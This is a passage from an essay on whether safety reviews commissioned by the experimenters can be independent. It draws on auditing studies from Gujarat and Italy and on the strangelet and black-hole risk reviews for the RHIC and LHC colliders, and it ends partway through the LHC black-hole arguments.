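# Safety reviews commissioned by the experimenters themselves: particle colliders, gain-of-function research and frontier AI

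## What makes a safety review independent

A safety review assesses, before or during an activity, whether it could cause serious harm. Regulators of bridges, drugs and aircraft can draw on long records of past failures, but no such record exists for experiments that go beyond what anyone has done before. Physicists have built colliders that smash particles together at energies no earlier machine had reached. Virologists have made pathogens more transmissible or virulent, which is the disputed part of gain-of-function research (research that gives an organism a new or enhanced property). AI developers train models with new abilities, some of them dangerous. The people best able to judge whether such work could end in disaster often want it to go ahead.

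The organisation that commissions a safety review usually chooses or pays the reviewers, and often it will also run or fund the experiment. Such a review may still be right. Laboratory staff would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and they may be the only people who can do the relevant calculation. But an outsider who cannot check the calculation has to judge, from how the review was set up, whether the reviewers were free to give an unwelcome answer.

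### How a reviewer can depend on the reviewed

Employment is the most obvious tie that can compromise a reviewer's independence. Staff who test their own company's AI model are paid by that company, and their managers decide what they work on next. An outside consultant has no manager there but may still be influenced by the fee.

Choosing reviewers affects a review differently from paying them, though the two often go together. A laboratory that picks its reviewers can pick physicists who already believe the machine is safe. The outcome is then fairly predictable, even if every reviewer is sincere and unpaid.

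Some reviewers take no money and owe their appointment to nobody, but will later need data, a seat on the next panel or early use of the next model. If the organisation under review controls that access, a harsh verdict puts it at risk. Reviewers may also have a career interest in the field as a whole. A virologist at a distant university may have no connection with the laboratory that proposes an experiment, but may still lose out if the review leads to tighter rules for everyone in the field. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* makes the related point that scientists tend to like their own fields and may benefit personally when similar research wins funding.

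Shared assumptions are the hardest form of dependence to detect, because nobody profits from them. Reviewers who learned the same theory as the experimenters and use the same models will tend to overlook the same mistakes. Moving the reviewers to another institution or changing who pays them does not change their assumptions.

### Why expertise and independence conflict

Choosing reviewers further from the field is the natural remedy for shared careers and assumptions, but those reviewers know less. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) measured this trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. She treated a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Reviewers were better informed about projects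 in their own area but also more biased about them. The benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so seeking impartial reviewers could make funding decisions worse.

Closeness to a field does not always make reviewers lenient. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* reports on research suggesting that the reviewers who know a field best often give the harshest critiques.

Grant committees are an imperfect guide to safety panels. Li could compare the committees' decisions with later citations, and a committee that backs the wrong project only wastes some money. Members of a grant committee also come from rival areas, so one member's favouritism may offset another's. On a safety panel drawn from a single field, everyone may have an interest in letting the work proceed. That risk weakens the case for a panel made up only of insiders, but there is still reason to include experts, since a reviewer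 who cannot follow the argument offers little protection.

### Five elements and six questions

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has a general standard for oversight in areas where unlikely accidents could have far-reaching effects. It applied the standard to nuclear safety in 2008 and to laboratories handling dangerous pathogens in 2017. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) sets out its five elements:

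- Ability to perform reviews: the overseer can carry out reviews and has the working knowledge to judge compliance with the requirements.
- Transparency: those whom the operations most affect can get key information.
- Technical expertise: the overseer has enough staff with the skill to make sound safety and security assessments.
- Independence: the overseer is "structurally distinct and separate from the entities it oversees".
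- Enforcement authority: the overseer has clear and sufficient power to require compliance.

GAO used the list in 2023 to assess the federal review of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and found shortcomings in the first two elements.

Structural independence means only that the reviewer is organisationally separate from the body under review and does not report to it. An office could meet this definition and still recruit all its staff from the field it oversees, or rely on that field for all its data. GAO lists both expertise and independence but offers no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

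The standard also assumes a permanent overseer with legal powers, whereas many safety reviews are single reports by panels that then disband. Six simpler questions apply to both arrangements and can be used to compare a collider panel, a federal committee on virus research and a company's tests of its own AI model.

1. Who chose the reviewers? The answer shows whether the experimenters could select for a favourable view.
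2. Who paid them? Salaries and fees count, and so does the prospect of later work.
3. Who decided what they reviewed? Reviewers can answer the question in front of them honestly while the real danger lies outside it. Where a separate body reviews only some projects, much depends on referral, the step at which someone decides that a project must go to that body.
4. What evidence did they see? A panel with access to raw data can catch errors that a panel with a summary cannot.
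5. Who controlled publication? If the commissioning body can edit or withhold the report, outsiders may never learn of a disagreement.
6. What force did the verdict have? Some reviewers can stop a project, and others can only advise.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such arrangements change what reviewers report comes from factories. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution on three visits a year and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strict on paper. No audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid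 about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their sample was the 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit audits by private firms. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

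- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, at the same spot and for the same pollutants, typically about ten days after the auditor.
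- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To score each auditor's accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the repeat readings. They averaged the results separately for six water pollutants and three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant perfect agreement, and a negative score meant the auditor had understated the pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

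When engineers repeated the readings at plants under the old rules, they found that the audits were often wrong. For suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

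Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Better auditors cannot explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them. Some false reporting persisted, as auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the engineers found 14%.

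The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the drop, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the standard. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the standard, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the standard. Honest reports changed the plants' behavior mainly where a penalty was likely, which supports GAO's decision to include enforcement authority in its list.

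Gujarat later adopted much of the scheme. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that since 2015 a computer system has randomly assigned auditors across the state and plants have paid a fixed fee.

### Which change mattered

The experiment cannot show which of its four changes, or which combination of them, improved reporting, because every plant under the new rules received all four. To separate their effects, the researchers would have had to test different changes on different groups of plants, and 473 plants were too few for that. They also had reason to think that the changes depended on one another. Higher pay without repeat checks would have left room for bribes. With repeat checks but no random assignment, auditors could still have won business by being known as lenient. With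 random assignment at the old price, the fee would not have paid for the measurements. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that this pay contributed. But that comparison was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time.

An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who appoints the auditor. Until 2012, mayors in effect chose the auditors of their own municipal budgets. Towns then switched to drawing auditors at random as the sitting auditors' terms ended, while the rules on pay stayed the same. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later, and found that a randomly drawn auditor raised a town's net budget surplus by 8% and its debt repayments by 9%.

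Even this reform changed more than one thing. The draw brought almost 14,000 new auditors into the pool and nearly ended reappointment. Under the old system 57% of auditors had won a second term, compared with about 1% under the new one. The end of reappointment also offers evidence on whether the prospect of future access influences reviewers. The reform had a larger effect in towns whose outgoing auditor was in a first term, and could still hope for a second, than in towns whose auditor had nothing more to gain from the mayor. Vannutelli regards this as suggestive. The gains also grew with the auditors' expertise, which Vannutelli reads as a possible trade-off between bias and information, much like the one Li found at NIH.

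A laboratory experiment is less realistic but separates choosing from paying more cleanly. In Pensamiento and Valdés's *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, participants acting as auditors saw ambiguous evidence about a firm's conduct and then reported on it. According to the online appendix, auditors gave a favourable report 74% of the time when the firm had both chosen and paid them, 60% when it had only paid them, and 64% when it had done neither. In a second study the gaps were smaller (69%, 64% and 62%), and without statistical controls they could have been due to chance. Auditors chosen by firms seem to have felt indebted to them, though they did not think better of them. Firms favoured auditors with a lenient record.

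On this evidence, an organisation could keep paying for its reviews so long as someone else picked the reviewers. But in *Audit fees via an indirect payment channel and professional skepticism* (2018), auditors from the largest accounting firms in South Korea were more sceptical when an intermediary passed on the client's fee, so payment may matter too. And in *Auditor Hiring Control*, experienced auditors saw management as more powerful when it controlled hiring, and those who saw it as more powerful were more willing to challenge it. The case against letting the reviewed party choose its reviewers is still stronger than the case against letting it pay them, but it rests mostly on studies of budgets, factories and games played for tokens.

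### From pollution readings to unprecedented risks

Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest they studied exists in every market for third-party audits, but they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. For safety reviews of unprecedented experiments, the main obstacle is that nobody can go back and measure the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, as an engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and repeat a reading. If a panel puts the chance of disaster at one in a million when it is really one in a thousand, the experiment will still end safely 999 times in 1,000, and the panel will appear to have been right. In such a case there is no measured error on which to base reviewers' pay, and very little evidence on which to base their reputation.

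Random assignment also requires a supply of roughly interchangeable reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year. There may be only a few dozen people in the world who are competent to judge a new question in particle physics, and many of them hope to use the collider.

Auditors in Gujarat were making numbers up, and the engineers who checked their work used the same instruments and standard procedures. That is a good way to catch fabrication, but it would not have revealed a fault in the procedures themselves. In a review by honest scientists, a wrong assumption shared by both sides may be the greater worry.

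More of the Gujarat method applies where part of a review can be repeated. A second group of physicists can redo a calculation, inspectors can visit a laboratory, and an outside team can rerun a developer's tests on an AI model if the developer gives it access. Proposals for auditing AI developers rely heavily on such reruns. Repeating a test can show that a developer reported its results truthfully, but deciding whether those results mean the model is safe requires judgement, so it matters a great deal who chose the reviewers.

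## The 1999 review of Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy facility on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine would strip gold atoms of their electrons and drive the nuclei in opposite directions around a 3.8-kilometre ring to collide head-on at 99.995% of the speed of light. Physicists hoped the heat of the collisions would melt protons and neutrons into the quarks and gluons inside them, recreating the state of the universe just after the Big Bang.

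### From a magazine letter to a panel

After *Scientific American* ran an article about RHIC in March 1999, worried readers wrote in to ask whether the collider could make a black hole. The magazine asked the theoretical physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) recounts how his reply backfired. Wilczek ruled out black holes but added that RHIC might make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of strange quark matter. He compared the feared result to "ice-9", the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans on contact. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but reporters picked up the idea, and in July the London *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

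That month Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, appointed four physicists to look into the matter: Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek himself, then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Jaffe chaired the panel. On 4 August, while the panel was still working, MIT's student newspaper published an interview in which Jaffe called the safety question absurd. He said Marburger was in a difficult position, because ignoring the question would damage the laboratory's reputation, but appointing a panel would make people think there must be a problem.

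All four members received research money from the Department of Energy, which owned the collider. They disclosed this on the first page of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999). Busza and Jaffe worked under the same agreement at MIT, Sandweiss had two grants and Wilczek had one. The department is the main funder of particle physics in the United States, so Marburger would have struggled to find American experts without its funding.

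The members also had a stake in the experiment. According to Johnson, Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risks, noted that each of them either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results for his own theoretical work. Jaffe had published on strange matter since 1984, and Wilczek had told *Scientific American* readers that making a strangelet would be "an extraordinary discovery".

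Marburger asked the panel to collect the arguments about the safety of each disaster scenario in one report. He did not ask how small a risk would be small enough. The panel found all the scenarios "firmly excluded" and saw no reason for delay. Brookhaven National Laboratory put the full report on its website, where anyone could check the calculations, and announced it on 6 October. The laboratory had celebrated the commissioning of the machine two days earlier, according to its *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

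### Black holes and the vacuum

The panel dealt briefly with two of the three scenarios. A body becomes a black hole when the ratio 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where M is its mass, R its radius, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. The panel estimated that even if all the energy of a RHIC collision were squeezed into the space of the flattened nuclei, the ratio would be no more than about 10⁻²². It added that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would come close to 1. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) describes how theorists undercut that forecast in 2001 by proposing extra dimensions of space.

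The second fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could tip it into a more stable one, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light. The panel did not want to rely on theory alone, so it turned to cosmic rays, the fast particles that cross space and sometimes collide with one another. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated how many such collisions had taken place in the part of the universe whose past could have affected us. For iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, the figure was about 10⁴⁷. RHIC was due to produce about 2×10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Gold is far rarer than iron in cosmic rays, but even after a generous allowance for that, cosmic rays had already produced many more comparable collisions than RHIC would.

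### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

Ordinary matter is made of up and down quarks. Strange matter would contain many strange quarks as well, and some theorists had suggested that it might be the more stable form. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei, which are positive, and absorb them. It could go on growing until it had consumed the Earth and left a ball about 100 metres in radius. The panel set out four conditions for this to happen, and a reason to doubt each:

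- Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. Searches had found no trace of it anywhere.
- Very small lumps would have to last long enough to do harm. Surface effects should make small lumps unstable.
- A collision would have to produce one. Strangelets are cold and dense, and the debris of a heavy-ion collision is extremely hot.
- The strangelet would have to be negatively charged. Theory favoured a positive charge, and a positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in matter like an ordinary nucleus.

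The panel thought theory alone was enough to exclude the danger, because several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for it to be real. In a revised version of the report, the panel estimated that even if a negative strangelet about as heavy as a neon nucleus could exist, the chance of RHIC making one in its lifetime would be around 2×10⁻³⁵.

The panel also offered evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and it has survived about five billion years of cosmic-ray iron striking the iron in its surface. By the panel's count, there had been about 10²⁸ such collisions, enough to produce about 10¹⁷ dangerous strangelets if RHIC could be expected to produce even one.

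A weakness of this argument is that strangelets could move much more slowly at RHIC than on the Moon. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, the products fly onwards at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet among them would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop. At RHIC the motions of the two beams cancel, so a strangelet made in the middle of the collision could emerge almost at rest and survive. If strangelets form only in the middle of collisions, the Moon's survival is no evidence that RHIC is safe. The panel thought that assumption physically unreasonable.

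### The argument from exploding stars

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, took the assumption seriously and built their paper around it. All three worked in the theory division of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They did not report to Brookhaven, but CERN was planning its own heavy-ion collisions at higher energy. They thanked Jaffe for discussions, and the panel thanked them for an early copy of their paper.

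They looked for places where nature could make slow strangelets and identified deep space, where two cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on. A slow strangelet made there would drift into a gas cloud and end up inside a new star, which it would turn into strange matter in an outburst resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that number by half. That limits the chance of making a slow strangelet to less than 10⁻¹⁹ per RHIC collision. The collider was to produce 2×10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance is below 2×10⁻⁹ a year, or 2×10⁻⁸ over ten years.

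The panel soon found a gap in this argument too, after correspondence with Walter Wagner, one of the readers whose letters had started the affair, and Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. If strangelets decayed after more than a ten-millionth of a second but in much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, those made in space would vanish before they reached a star, while those made at RHIC would have time to stop in nearby matter and start growing. The panel thought this contrived, but conceded in its revised version that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

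Each group doubted the evidence the other relied on. Dar and colleagues wrote that theory could not settle whether RHIC would make strangelets, and they saw a loophole in the Moon argument. The panel trusted theory and found a loophole in the argument from stars. Both groups were certain that the collider was safe, and press coverage focused on that agreement.

### "A comfortable margin of error"

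Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing. He asked whether the evidence from the Moon and stars would be reassuring on its own, as both groups had suggested.

That evidence yields a risk bound, an upper limit on the probability of a harm. The panel calculated its lunar bounds under several assumptions about which cosmic-ray collisions can fairly represent RHIC's. The chance of catastrophe over ten years was below about 2×10⁻¹⁰ under the most favourable assumption, and below 2×10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) under two more cautious ones. The first version of the report described both weaker bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a one-in-10,000 bound on the destruction of the Earth, and suspected that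 the panel had been confused.

In a note added in July 2015, he guessed at the source of the confusion. On the assumptions behind the weakest bound, a collider certain to cause disaster would imply about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon over the Moon's lifetime. The chance of the Moon surviving that is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster, which can be mistaken for overwhelming evidence of safety. If the chance of disaster at RHIC is p, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon is 10,000 × p, and the Moon survives with probability e^(−10,000p). For p = 1/10,000 that is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so the Moon's survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. A bound with the usual 95% confidence would be about three times weaker.

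The same note corrects an error of Kent's own. Earlier versions of his paper, including the one published in a journal, gave the panel's most conservative bound as one in 5,000, twice the correct figure. Johnson, a law professor, could not derive the number from the report and wrote to ask about it.

The other group had also misread its own result. Dar and colleagues concluded from a bound of one in 500 million per year that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". A machine with exactly that yearly risk would more likely than not destroy the Earth within that time. The panel described the CERN group's result as 10⁸ times smaller than safety required. Multiplying 2×10⁻⁸ by 10⁸ gives 2, so by that standard a collider could count as safe even if it were almost certain to end the world within a few years.

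These were all mistakes about what a probability means for a decision, not about particle physics, and a risk analyst would probably have caught them quickly. One group was organisationally separate from Brookhaven, but that did not help, because its members had the same training as the panel, with the same gap in it.

The panel responded quickly, issuing a second version in May 2000 with refined calculations that tightened the lunar bounds tenfold. It removed the word "comfortable" and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. It now gave a bound of 1, which excludes nothing, for the assumption closest to the real experiment, gold striking iron at RHIC's own energy.

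### From a bound to expected deaths

Kent proposed judging the bounds by expected deaths, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With a world population of about 6×10⁹, the main bound from the CERN group gives

2×10⁻⁸ × 6×10⁹ = 120.

The table applies the same sum to the panel's bounds after revision.

| Collisions taken as a stand-in for RHIC's | Bound in the panel's first version | Bound after revision | Expected deaths the later bound allows |
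|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron on the Moon, at lower energy | 2×10⁻¹⁰ | 2×10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron on the Moon, at lower energy | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron on the Moon, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Heavy nuclei in space (Dar and colleagues) | not applicable | 2×10⁻⁸ | 120 |

These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not predictions of deaths. If the risk were higher, the Moon would probably have been destroyed or there would be more supernovae. This evidence is consistent with both a risk just under the bound and no risk at all, and Kent pointed out that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. To test whether a bound was reassuring enough, he asked whether one would still go ahead knowing that the risk equalled it. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example through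 a radiation leak.

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent defends the calculation on the premises that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and that a community should not prefer a gamble to the certainty of its average outcome. Together, these imply that a 2×10⁻⁸ chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. It is hard to see which premise De Rújula would have rejected.

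Kent then compared the bounds with established policy on radiation. For nuclear waste sites, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required a yearly risk below one in a million for certain accidents that might kill about five people. Scaling this limit up to the whole human population gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations as well would lower it to about 10⁻²².

Critics could object that no experiment could meet a standard that strict, and that it leaves out the benefits of research. Kent thought the second objection partly fair, but replied that a case based on benefits would have to admit that the risk might not be negligible, and nobody at Brookhaven had made such a case. Some policymakers at the two laboratories preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroid impacts, roughly 10⁻⁹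 a year. Brookhaven staff discussed this test in a memo to Marburger in February 2000, four months after the laboratory had announced that the collider was safe. That order of events supports Kent's main recommendation, to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone calculates whether a particular machine meets it.

### Whether theory was enough

The panel replied that the bounds had never been essential, and in the second version it stressed that theory alone excluded a disaster. Kent said this position might be defensible but was not the case "originally made and publicised". He was right about the publicity, since in the laboratory's announcement Marburger appealed to natural collisions that had gone on for billions of years without harm. But the first version had already said, in one sentence, that theoretical considerations would suffice, so the panel did not invent this defence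 under pressure. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent himself listed ways round the evidence from the Moon and stars and noted that they did not affect the theoretical arguments.

It is harder to say how far an outsider should trust those arguments. The panel's estimate of 2×10⁻³⁵ is so small that the risk would remain negligible after almost any error in the physics, provided that the underlying model is roughly right. But the panel admitted that physicists could only imperfectly predict complex phenomena from the theory of quarks, and strange matter is a complex phenomenon that nobody has observed. This is why independent evidence was attractive. In a commentary in *Nature*, the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" could not calm fears of so total a disaster, but they held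 that the two papers had answered the question decisively. Their endorsement was not entirely detached, since Glashow had written a paper on strange matter with De Rújula in 1984.

Other readers doubted the panel's motives more than its physics. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who had led the Pugwash disarmament conferences, considered the danger tiny but thought the physicists involved cared more about public relations than objectivity. Martin Rees, whose cosmic-ray estimate the panel had used for the vacuum scenario, wrote that the theorists seemed to have set out to reassure the public. Johnson quotes both. Jaffe's remarks to the student newspaper make the charge plausible, but the panel could have wanted to reassure people and still been correct.

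### Authorisation on the first version

Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven neither sought new authorisation based on the revised version nor drew the press's attention to it, and he believed it should have done both. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected report.

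No outside body could make Brookhaven reconsider. The Department of Energy regulates its own research, as Johnson explains, and Wagner's lawsuits in San Francisco in 1999 and New York in 2000 ended without any court examining whether the risk was acceptable. The review's findings went to the director who had asked for the review, and he could act on them as he chose.

For future cases, Kent wanted serious research well before any risky experiment, with debate that included "experts with no stake" in it. He did not wholly meet a strict reading of this condition himself, since his paper acknowledges financial support from CERN as well as British public funders. That support did not stop him from citing De Rújula's "absurd" remark as a warning to anyone inclined to trust the risk analysis of scientists "chosen by institutions to argue for the safety of their experiments". However, he wrote on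 his own initiative, not as a reviewer picked by CERN. This fits evidence from auditing that being chosen by the reviewed party can matter more than being paid by it.

### The call for a new review in 2014

The panel had assessed a ten-year programme of gold collisions at a fixed design. By 2014 RHIC was preparing for its fourteenth run and had also collided copper and uranium. Johnson and Michael Baram, an emeritus law professor at Boston University, called for a new review in a newspaper article. They addressed their call to a nine-member commission that Congress had just set up to examine the cost-effectiveness of the national laboratories. Zyga (2014) set out their reasons in *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?* RHIC would run at 18 times its design luminosity (the rate of collisions). It would also spend three weeks at a beam energy of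 7.3 GeV per nucleon, against a design value of 100. The 1999 panel had written that the most dangerous collisions were probably those at much lower energy than RHIC's. Johnson added that the original assessment "lacked independence".

The higher luminosity weakens the old bounds. With 18 times as many collisions, the CERN group's limit of one in 500 million per year becomes about one in 28 million. The lower energy makes the limit per collision stricter, because low-energy cosmic rays are much more common than high-energy ones, so collisions at low energy have happened far more often in nature. By the formula in Dar and colleagues, the limit per collision at 7.3 GeV is roughly 4,000 times stricter than at 100 GeV. A new panel might well have reached the old conclusion, but it would have had to do these calculations for the machine as it then was.

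Brookhaven had told Johnson and Baram by email in January 2014, shortly before their article appeared, that its physicists considered the programme safe from any such risk because collisions up to then had caused "no issue". Johnson objected that a strangelet might grow inside the Earth for years before anyone noticed. Even if any harm would have appeared at once, 14 years of safe running could rule out only a fairly high yearly risk, and nobody had suggested the risk was that high. In 2016 Johnson wrote that RHIC had undergone no new safety assessment since the first.

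Brookhaven staff were still being referred to the 1999 review in RHIC's last week of collisions. On 3 February 2026 Craner (2026), in *TAKE FIVE for Safety*, a talk for staff, quoted Jaffe and Marburger's conclusions from the original announcement and pointed the audience to the report. RHIC collided its last beams, of oxygen nuclei, three days later (*Final collisions for the RHIC*, CERN Courier, 2026). Engineers will now convert its tunnel into a collider for electrons and ions, at an expected cost of $2.8 billion. *A collider conversion* (Physics Today, 2026) gives the mid-2030s as the target for the first experiments.

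## CERN's safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider

While RHIC was starting up on Long Island, CERN was building a much more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a 27-kilometre tunnel under the French-Swiss border. The LHC mainly collides protons, at energies of up to 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts), but it also collides lead nuclei. Between 2002 and its launch in September 2008, it went through more layers of safety review than RHIC had, and CERN's staff or governing bodies were involved in all of them.

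### Four layers of review

Sometime before June 2002, CERN's director-general asked six physicists, the LHC Safety Study Group, to study the dangers of heavy-ion collisions at the LHC. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* notes that one of the six worked at CERN, though the laboratory described the panel as independent. The panel had a larger share of outsiders than the group that later updated its work. In 2003 the Safety Study Group reported that black holes made by the collider posed no conceivable risk.

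In 2007, as the opening approached and the press and public asked questions, CERN's management set up a second group, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, to update the report. CERN never presented the group as independent. Its five members reported their findings in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann belonged to CERN's theory division. The review places the fifth member, Igor Tkachev, at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow, but *The Black Hole Case* counts him as a CERN physicist too, because the review's first version gave him a CERN affiliation that a September 2008 revision removed.

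Insiders could add a close knowledge of new data, which mattered for judging the risk from strangelets. RHIC had by then been running for several years, and the particles from its collisions matched those expected from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of a strangelet forming there to the chance of finding an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot, and the protons and neutrons needed to build a strangelet would be spread more thinly, so the danger should be lower than at RHIC. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the results supported the 1999 panel's use of iron striking the Moon as a stand-in for gold. The group added that the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions would test whether the furnace model still held.

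For black holes, the group relied on a companion paper, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), by Steven Giddings and Mangano. Giddings, a theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took up the question because an earlier paper of his had helped to raise it, and Mangano offered to join him. CERN did not appoint Giddings, but in 2006 it had approved him for a visiting post, which he held in 2009. Mangano was also a member of the group, and the paper's acknowledgements thank the other four members. The paper added nine months of detailed calculation, but it was hardly a separate check on the group's report.

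In May 2008 both documents went to the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the CERN Council, where the member states govern the laboratory. Five physicists signed the committee's assessment: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. They had not written the argument they were reviewing, and they advised the Council rather than the management that had commissioned the work. CERN released the two papers only after the committee had approved them.

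### From "out of reach" to "evaporating"

The 1999 panel had forecast that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, but in 2001 Giddings and Scott Thomas, and separately Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg, showed that the LHC might. This would require space to have extra dimensions too small to notice. Gravity would then be far stronger at very short distances than everyday experience suggests, and two colliding protons might concentrate enough energy to form a microscopic black hole. Giddings suggested that the LHC could produce one every second.

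The 2003 group accepted that on this theory black holes "will be produced". It considered them harmless because Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974, from quantum theory, that black holes give off radiation and so lose mass. The smaller the hole, the hotter it is and the faster it shrinks, and one made at the LHC should disappear in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

No one has ever observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it. Critics of the LHC cited the remark. Unruh told the *New York Times* that they had missed his point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate.

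CERN's reviewers responded in 2008 with further arguments. Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to evaporate before reaching the detector walls, and they gave a second reason to expect decay that does not depend on Hawking's calculation. If quarks can combine to make a black hole, quantum theory allows the hole to turn back into quarks. Giddings and Mangano then assumed that both arguments were wrong and examined whether a stable black hole could hurt anyone.

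### The argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars

The safety argument starts with cosmic rays, as it did in the RHIC papers. A cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts, striking a proton at rest, produces a collision equivalent to one at the LHC. Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 3×10²² cosmic rays of at least that energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was due to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors. The Earth had therefore already undergone about 100,000 times as many such collisions as the LHC's whole programme would produce.

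As with strangelets, the comparison with cosmic rays is weakened by a difference in speed: a few of the LHC's black holes, unlike those made by cosmic rays, might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Electrically charged holes would slow down as they passed through matter, so even among those made by cosmic rays, the Earth could stop holes with a mass of up to about 7 TeV and the Sun could stop much heavier ones. Both bodies have survived, which rules out danger from charged holes. A neutral hole made by a cosmic ray would usually pass straight through either body, because only gravity would act on it.

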